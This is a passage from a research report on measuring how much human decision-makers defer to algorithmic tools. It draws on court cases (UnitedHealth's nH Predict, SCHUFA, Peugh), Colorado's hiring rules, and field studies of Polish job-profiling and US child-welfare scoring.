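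The filing also acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still qualifies, though the coordinators make the final decision on the dates. A tool could shorten stays through the schedule alone. Suppose physicians never see a prediction and wrongly end coverage in 10% of reviews. A patient who faces one review has a 10% chance of losing coverage too early. If a short predicted stay leads to four reviews instead, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. A log of the physicians' decisions would not mention the tool, so the audit trail has to include the predicted discharge date, the review dates and who chose them.

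### What the Minnesota court has asked for

The family of Gene Lokken is among the plaintiffs who sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Lokken was 91 when he broke a leg and an ankle. Potter writes that the insurer covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation and that the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the contract claims continue. UnitedHealth had promised in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the dispute is now about whether nH Predict took their place.

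The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated March 9, shows what evidence a court may consider relevant to that question. UnitedHealth must produce records dating back to November 2017 of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations on this kind of care. It must also produce documents on whether its developers designed the tool to replace physicians' decisions, and on what its internal AI review board did. It does not have to produce the source code. Records of staff incentives are more useful here, because the code can show how the tool calculates a length of stay but not what happens to an employee who disagrees with it.

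The order also allows a before-and-after comparison. UnitedHealth wanted to withhold everything from before July 2019, when it began using the tool. The court refused, finding that changes in incentives, discipline and denials at that point were directly relevant. It cited a Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Because the contractor and the tool arrived together, their effects can't be separated in that figure. UnitedHealth says naviHealth also manages care in rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute hospitals without using nH Predict. Those facilities could serve as a comparison group, but the court ruled their policies and practices irrelevant because the plaintiffs had offered no evidence to the contrary.

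The plaintiffs' most quoted number is weaker evidence than the staff targets. They allege that the tool has a 90% error rate, which Potter traces to the share of appealed denials that were reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. For every 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody has checked the other 99,800, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be almost anything. People with strong cases may also be more likely to appeal.

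The court has not decided whether nH Predict determines coverage. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), filed in August, shows that the plaintiffs had not yet asked the court to let them represent other patients as a class. On September 1, a magistrate judge let UnitedHealth add to its defence and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to name their experts (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026).

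### A credit score that banks almost always follow

The Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide in 2023 whether a score can count as a decision when someone else acts on it. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, it gave her the score and an outline of the method, but kept the weights secret and said that its customers made the decisions.

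EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Without this rule, there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the credit agency could deny deciding anything and the lender usually would not know how the score worked.

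The Court accepted the referring German court's finding as proof that lenders drew strongly on the score. When a consumer applied for a loan, too low a score led to refusal in almost all cases. In this report's terms, the override rate for low scores was very low. A bank that read every application might still refuse the same people for its own reasons. The Court did not require anyone to show what the bank would have done with a different score, or that the scores were inaccurate. Its test would therefore treat a bank that follows an accurate score much like one that follows an inaccurate score.

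### Sentences that move with the guidelines

The US Supreme Court used better evidence of influence in *Peugh v. United States* (2013), though the advice in that case came from a rulebook, not software. Federal sentencing guidelines give a range of months for each combination of offence and criminal history. They have been advisory since 2005, but a judge must still calculate the range first and explain any departure from it.

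Marvin Peugh committed bank fraud when the guidelines would have recommended 30 to 37 months in prison. By the time he was sentenced, they recommended 70 to 87 months for the same conduct, and the judge gave him 70. The Constitution forbids increasing the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. The government argued that a change in mere advice could not increase the punishment.

The Court disagreed by five votes to four. It cited figures showing that since 2007 judges had gone above or below the range in less than a fifth of cases, not counting departures that the government had asked for. If those departures are counted, only a little over half of sentences in 2011 fell within the range. The Court also pointed to data from the US Sentencing Commission showing that when a range moved up or down, sentences moved with it. This is much stronger evidence of influence than the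 agreement rate, because judges who merely happened to agree with the old range would have had no reason to impose longer sentences for the same conduct when it rose.

Peugh had to show only that the change created a significant risk of a longer sentence, not that the guidelines were binding in practice. An influence well below 1 can create that risk. Justice Thomas, in dissent, attributed any such risk to the guidelines' persuasive force rather than to any legal effect. The statistics can't rule out that judges found the new ranges convincing, in which case at least some of their agreement was warranted. The majority did not need to settle why judges followed the guidelines, because the reason does not change the length of the sentence.

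### Colorado puts the burden on the employer

Colorado's new rules presume that a tool materially influenced a hiring decision if it gives a person a rank, score, classification or recommendation and the employer looks at that output before or during the decision. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text. The state's attorney general adopted the rules on November 19, 2026, for a law on automated decisions that takes effect on January 1, 2027.

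The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information besides the tool's output, and had enough time, authority and expertise to do so. A decision that went against the output also counts as evidence. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and sees their scores. The presumption applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

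The presumption puts the burden of proof on the side that has the records. A rejected applicant can't find out how long a manager spent on her work samples, but the employer can log it. The rebuttal evidence is less convincing, because it shows only that the manager could have formed an independent view. A manager who interviewed every candidate may still have rated answers more generously when the tool had scored the candidate highly. A single decision against the tool doesn't prove much either, since an employer could hire a low-ranked candidate now and then just to have an example.

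An employer would have stronger evidence if the manager recorded a provisional decision on each candidate before seeing the scores, because the log would then show how often the manager switched to the tool's choice. The attorney general's office published draft rules in August and asked for comments on how to define material influence, according to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026). *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, reports that regulators wanted help choosing between two tests.

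CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, objected that Colorado's statute covers too much because an output need only be a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one. It correctly contrasted this with California's rules, which apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. California's wording is close to what it means for advice to be binding in practice, while Colorado's would cover a tool with an influence of perhaps 0.05.

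As of early December 2026, the rules are adopted but not yet final, and a court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI has suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge issues a ruling. The presumption applies only to whether the law covers a tool, not to whether an employer discriminated against anyone.

Federal agencies face an easier test for their own tools. A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires safeguards if an AI output is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. In the opinion article *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) objects that the Department of Homeland Security has cited human review to classify several immigration tools as not meeting this test. One such system scans the border from towers and alerts agents when it detects a person. Agents can check an alert, but they will not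 check a stretch of border where there was no alert, so a log of their reviews would not include it.

### Independence in the UK committee's report

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on September 14, 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concludes that the "mere presence" of a human does not make involvement meaningful (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee argues that reviewers should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output.

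Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their view in the time available. A care coordinator may be well informed and convinced that a patient needs another week, but face dismissal for saying so. The committee's report makes recommendations to the government and is not law, and a court applying its standard would still have to decide what evidence shows independence.

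The table sets these tests against the questions that this report asks of all evidence.

| Legal test or standard | Does the advice move the decision? | Do reviewers catch its errors? | Does reliance follow reliability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | Yes, inferred from refusals after low scores | Not part of the test | Not part of the test |
| *Peugh* | Yes, shown by sentences that moved with the range | Not part of the test | Not part of the test |
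| UnitedHealth contract claims | Yes, whether the tool took the place of clinicians | Not directly | Not directly, though staff targets bear on it |
| Colorado's rules | Presumed if the decider saw the output | Only the conditions for it, such as time and expertise | Not part of the test |
| UK committee | Yes, whether the output simply shaped the reviewer's view | Only the conditions for it, such as being informed | Not part of the test |

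Because of the gap in the last column, an employer could rebut Colorado's presumption with excellent records of time, authority and expertise, yet keep using a tool whose accuracy had halved since the reviewers learned to trust it. To detect that, a regulator would need the employer to log the version of the tool behind each recommendation, any warnings staff received about it, and when they received them. The regulator could then check whether provisional and final decisions changed after a warning.

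## Interviews and observation in the workplace

Suppose the benefits office's log shows that a caseworker opened every document in a file, took nine minutes and accepted the recommendation to investigate. She may have thought the tool was wrong but accepted its advice because her supervisor had complained about her last two overrides. On the previous claim, she may have ticked the more lenient of two possible answers to keep the score below 60. The log would show neither, but researchers can learn about both by watching caseworkers at work and asking them about what they do.

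Interviews and observation can show why people agree with a tool, what they lose by disagreeing, and which decisions they make before anything is recorded. They are much worse for measuring how often any of this happens.

### How researchers watch people decide

The cheapest method is the semi-structured interview, in which the researcher has a list of topics but can follow up anything interesting. However, interviewees may describe the job as the manual does. Asking about specific moments the researcher has observed can make this harder. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), researchers first sat in on meetings at a child-welfare agency and noted when staff seemed pleased or frustrated with an algorithm. They then brought up those moments in 20 interviews with caseworkers, supervisors, programme directors and other staff.

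Shadowing means following a worker through the working day. In a contextual inquiry, the researcher also asks about each step as the worker handles a real case. Some projects last for years. According to LSE Impact Blog's *Book Review* (2020), the sociologist Sarah Brayne combined interviews, ride-alongs and participant observation in her fieldwork with the Los Angeles police from 2013 to 2018.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child-abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the risk scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool arrived. A researcher who shadowed only the senior workers could underestimate how closely the office's decisions match the scores.

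### Poland's three profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish labour offices used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. A counsellor interviewed each person and ticked answers to 16 questions. The software added eight facts already on file, such as age, education and length of unemployment. It then turned the answers into points and proposed a profile.

People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs. Those in the first, supposedly the most employable, had fewer options. Those in the third could get almost nothing, because the special programmes meant for them hardly existed. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article for the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

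Counsellors had the formal power to change the profile, but they had to type a justification and saw a warning in green on the screen that the system registered every change. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite a 2015 letter from the labour ministry to office directors. According to the letter, counsellors had changed the profile in only 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of them had done so at least once. In later figures, the share of changed profiles was below 4%.

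Counsellors used their power to change results less often than the 49.3% suggests. In 2014 the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people. If each counsellor had profiled half of them, or 117 people, and changed 0.58% of the results at random, about 49% of counsellors would have made at least one change (1 − 0.9942¹¹⁷). Many of the counsellors who used the power may therefore have used it only once.

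An excellent tool could also produce an override rate this low, but the counsellors had no good reason to think theirs was excellent. The ministry had adjusted the formula on pilot data so that about 20% of people would land in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third, without estimating anyone's chances of finding work. It also kept the formula secret until a court ruled against it in 2016. The counsellors had no track record to rely on, so only their own review could have justified agreeing with the tool.

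The interview for that review took an average of 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds a question, and in 2015 most interviews took no more than four minutes. Some people did not know the review was happening. One unemployed man told the researchers that the counsellor had simply started asking questions, and that he did not know which profile he was in.

In 2015 the ministry adjusted the formula again, aiming for a split of 15%, 70% and 15%. It expected the change to affect the profiles of more than 10% of unemployed people. If overrides stayed below 4%, counsellors probably accepted the new result for most of those people, much as US immigration officers did when their software was altered. But nobody appears to have compared override rates just before and after the change, and some counsellors had a less visible way to disagree.

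### Changing the answers instead of the profile

Counsellors could influence the profile by choosing which answers to tick. One question asked what made it hard for the person to take up work, but homelessness was not among its 22 possible answers. One counsellor told the researchers that she ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person whose only problem seemed to be the lack of an address. Another looked for a related problem on the list, such as poor health. At one office, staff made sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever the software calculated.

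The first two counsellors were trying to fit a person's real circumstances into a badly designed form. In the third practice, staff start with the profile they want and choose answers to produce it. HIIG also reports that some clerks adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected, while many others treated the computer's result as final. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that staff criticised the algorithm but were reluctant to override it, and that they worked around it without openly correcting it. Some staff therefore used the answers to obtain a different profile, but these studies do not establish how many did so or how often.

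Suppose a counsellor disagrees with the profile that the most natural answers would give in 60 of 1,000 cases. She overrides six of them openly and changes an answer in the other 54. The official override rate is 0.6%, although she rejected the tool's result in 6% of cases. If d is the share of cases in which counsellors disagree and act on it, and w is the share of those in which they change the answers instead of the profile, then

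Official override rate = d × (1 − w)

If the ministry's 0.58% left out half of the cases in which counsellors acted on disagreement, the actual rate would be about 1.2%. If it left out nine-tenths, the rate would be 5.8%. A log of edited inputs would show when a counsellor changed an answer after seeing the result, but not when a counsellor had already learned which answer to tick and ticked it the first time.

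Even a counsellor who did not want to steer the result had to use judgment. For example, she had to decide in seconds whether someone who would move abroad only for good pay counted as ready to move abroad. The unemployed person could not see or correct what she ticked. When she then accepted the proposed profile, she was partly agreeing with her own earlier judgments.

Allegheny's hotline tool takes its data from existing records, which leaves caseworkers little room to influence the result through what they enter. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) criticises older tools that rely on caseworkers to enter information, because the entries are often subjective and can lead to biased assessments. That criticism is fair, but entering the information also lets a thoughtful caseworker move someone out of the wrong group.

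### Why counsellors rarely said no

The interviews and documents give several reasons for the low override rate that have little to do with trusting the algorithm. Writing a justification took time, the ministry could check every change, and counsellors had hundreds of clients. Accepting the third profile could also save work. One counsellor said of clients with that profile, "I don't have to take care of them", and that this left her more time for those she could help.

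Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that earlier research had concentrated on the mental limitations that lead people to rely too much on automated systems, and had neglected the setting in which they work. The article combines several research methods and identifies four types of factors that shape how staff oversee a tool. The earlier Polish findings offer examples of each:

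| Type of factor | Example from the labour offices |
|---|---|
| Policy | The ministry kept the formula secret and could inspect changes |
| Organisation | An average of 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and interviews in shared rooms |
| Profession | Counsellors differed in how far they felt responsible for the decision |
| Technology | A green warning and a box for reasons appeared only when a counsellor disagreed |

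Staff in Poland were already critical of the algorithm, so training them to doubt it would probably have had less effect than removing the warning or requiring them to justify agreeing with it as well as disagreeing.

### Recorded meetings in Colorado

In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers meet to decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. The county randomly selected some teams to receive a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be placed outside the home within two years. It also videotaped 52 meetings. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) could transcribe 41 of the meetings, covering 207 reports.

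Teams with access to the score had instructions to discuss the report and reach a view before looking at the score. The transcripts therefore contain a provisional decision, the score, and what people said when the two conflicted.

The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. Both times, the team had decided not to investigate and then became more cautious. In one, the caseworkers saw a score of 16 and reconsidered a report of cuts that might have come from scratching. If about half of the 207 reports came with a score, two changes would be roughly 2% of the scored reports.

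When a score matched a team's view, the team accepted it and moved on. The researchers never saw a team question one. Teams tended to ignore scores in the middle of the range, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score contradicted their view, they usually explained why the tool had got it wrong. One caseworker guessed that the score would be 8, learned that it was 15, and decided to "stick with 8".

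Some of these explanations were sound. The score did not use the current report, so it could not reflect an injury first described there. But caseworkers sometimes wrongly attributed a score to a parent's criminal record, which the tool did not use. A worker can have a reason for rejecting a score without having detected an error, and transcripts alone do not show which scores were wrong.

Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether higher scores went with more investigations and found no significant association. They take this to confirm that scores rarely changed decisions. But the standard error is large enough that the odds of an investigation could still be about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. The recorded discussions are better evidence, because the researchers could see what the team thought before the score appeared.

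The staff would have struggled to adjust how much they relied on the tool if it had become less accurate. They had three hours of training, but some admitted they had not read the materials or did not know which records the score used. They also sometimes worried about going against the score. In one meeting, caseworkers feared that a supervisor would reverse their decision not to investigate "because of the score".

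### Resistance in a police department and a court

Fieldwork can also find people who avoid a tool altogether. For *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2020), Brayne and Christin combined long observation in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute identifies the tools they studied as PredPol, which Los Angeles police used to predict crime, and a pretrial risk assessment for prosecutors and judges.

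Police officers and legal professionals both feared that the software would devalue their skills and help managers watch them more closely. They responded by stalling or obscuring the data. The police were under more direct pressure to use the tools, while the legal professionals could ignore them without consequences. Brayne and Christin attribute this difference to the stricter hierarchy and closer supervision in the police.

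They conclude that the tools moved discretion to less visible and less accountable parts of the organisation. This makes it harder to tell who has deferred to what. A judge might follow every recommendation while a clerk decides which of two old charges to enter. The tool's advice would then be binding on the judge, even though the clerk's choice had settled the result. An auditor who interviewed only the judge would miss the clerk's role.

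Open resistance does not prove that a tool has no influence. An officer may complain about the software and still patrol the areas it recommends. To find out whether it influenced him, a researcher would have to compare where he went with where he would have gone without it, and observation alone cannot show the latter.

### Call workers and radiologists

In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) used interviews and contextual inquiry to study how child welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County made decisions with the county's scoring tool. They found that workers' reliance on the tool depended on what they knew about a family beyond the model's data, how they compared the tool's abilities with their own, and the pressures the organisation put on them.

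Workers also knew that the tool predicted whether the county would one day remove the child, while they had to decide whether today's report needed a visit. A call worker may therefore accept that the prediction is right and still decide against it. Counting that as a caught error would overstate how often workers catch the tool's errors, and it would be unfair to count it as her mistake.

GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) is the researchers' summary of a related study, which drew on interviews and four years of the county's decisions. It credits the workers with reducing the tool's racial disparities. One worker said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Disregarding old criminal records might have reduced the disparities, because a tool that counts them can penalise groups whom the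 police arrest more often. But the worker's remark does not prove that it did, and GroupLens leaves open whether the workers acted intentionally.

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) studied radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital who used AI tools to help diagnose breast and lung cancer and to estimate the age of children's bones. The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first impressions and came without reasons, which left the radiologists less certain.

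Radiologists in only one of the three departments regularly worked out how the AI's result related to their own reading and used it in the final judgment. Those in the other two did not examine the result this way, and it added little to their decisions. An organisation chart would not have shown this difference, because a human reviewed an AI result in all three departments.

### What fieldwork can miss

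These studies look closely at a few places:

| Setting | Method | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Polish labour offices | Interviews, documents and ministry statistics | Interviews in several offices |
| Douglas County, child welfare | Transcripts of meetings | 41 meetings, one county |
| A child-welfare agency | Observation, then interviews | 20 interviews, one agency |
| Police and criminal court | Long observation | One department and one court |
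| Allegheny County hotline | Interviews and contextual inquiry | One county |
| Radiology | Observation and interviews | Three departments, one hospital |

A small study can show that something happens, such as counsellors working around a profile, but it can easily miss something rare. If a worker gives in 1% of the time to a score she thinks is wrong, a researcher who watches 50 cases has about a 60% chance of never seeing it (0.99⁵⁰). Even a researcher who is watching when it happens might not recognise it, because giving in silently looks the same as agreeing.

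People may also behave differently when somebody is watching. In Douglas County, one caseworker asked whether the recording was part of the research. Eiermann and colleagues think staff were unlikely to be censoring themselves, since they chatted freely about their personal interests. But people who chat freely can still read files more carefully than usual. If a researcher sees someone approve recommendations without opening the files, the office has a problem, but careful reading may only be a response to being watched.

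In interviews, an employee has good reasons to say that she always makes up her own mind. She has much less reason to admit that she picks answers to get the profile she wants, so an admission is more convincing than a denial. Even honest people can be wrong about what influenced them. In the heart-sound trial, few physicians noticed that the tool was failing, although its bad advice was making them less accurate.

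The hardest problem is that a researcher cannot see what the worker would have decided without the tool. Douglas County came close to showing this, because teams formed a view before they opened the score. But they knew a score was coming and often guessed it, so their guess may already have affected the discussion. A caseworker who expects an 18 might argue for an investigation before anyone sees the score.

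### Using interviews and numbers together

Statistics can correct some of this. Staff at one Polish labour office estimated that a profiling interview took about seven minutes, while the ministry's system recorded a national average of 5.2. The estimate may have been right for that office, but applied nationally it would have overstated how much time counsellors had. Fundacja Panoptykon (2016), a Polish digital-rights group, combined statistics from 100 labour offices with interviews for its report on profiling, so it could compare individual accounts with broader data.

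In Colorado, the larger randomised trial found that teams with access to the scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports. The two changed decisions in the transcripts went the same way, and the discussions suggest that this was because caseworkers were afraid of leaving a child in danger. Two cases are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but the transcripts also show that caseworkers regarded middling scores as useless, which the trial alone would not have revealed. This gives analysts reason to look for influence at the two ends of the scale, where an average over all scores could hide it.

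Records of use can also help rule out deference. In a field experiment with 4,681 families, Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, found that child-welfare teams consulted an optional tool in at least 73% of decisions. If a team agreed with a score it never opened, it was not deferring to that score. Interviews could then explain why teams left some scores unopened. The teams might have found those cases obvious or stopped believing in the tool.

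The benefits office could use its log to choose whom to interview. It might pick some caseworkers who never override, some who often do, and some whose scores bunch just below 60, then go through recent claims with each of them. The interviewer should not be their supervisor, and the office should promise not to use the answers for discipline. Otherwise, caseworkers who adjust their answers will have a reason to hide it.
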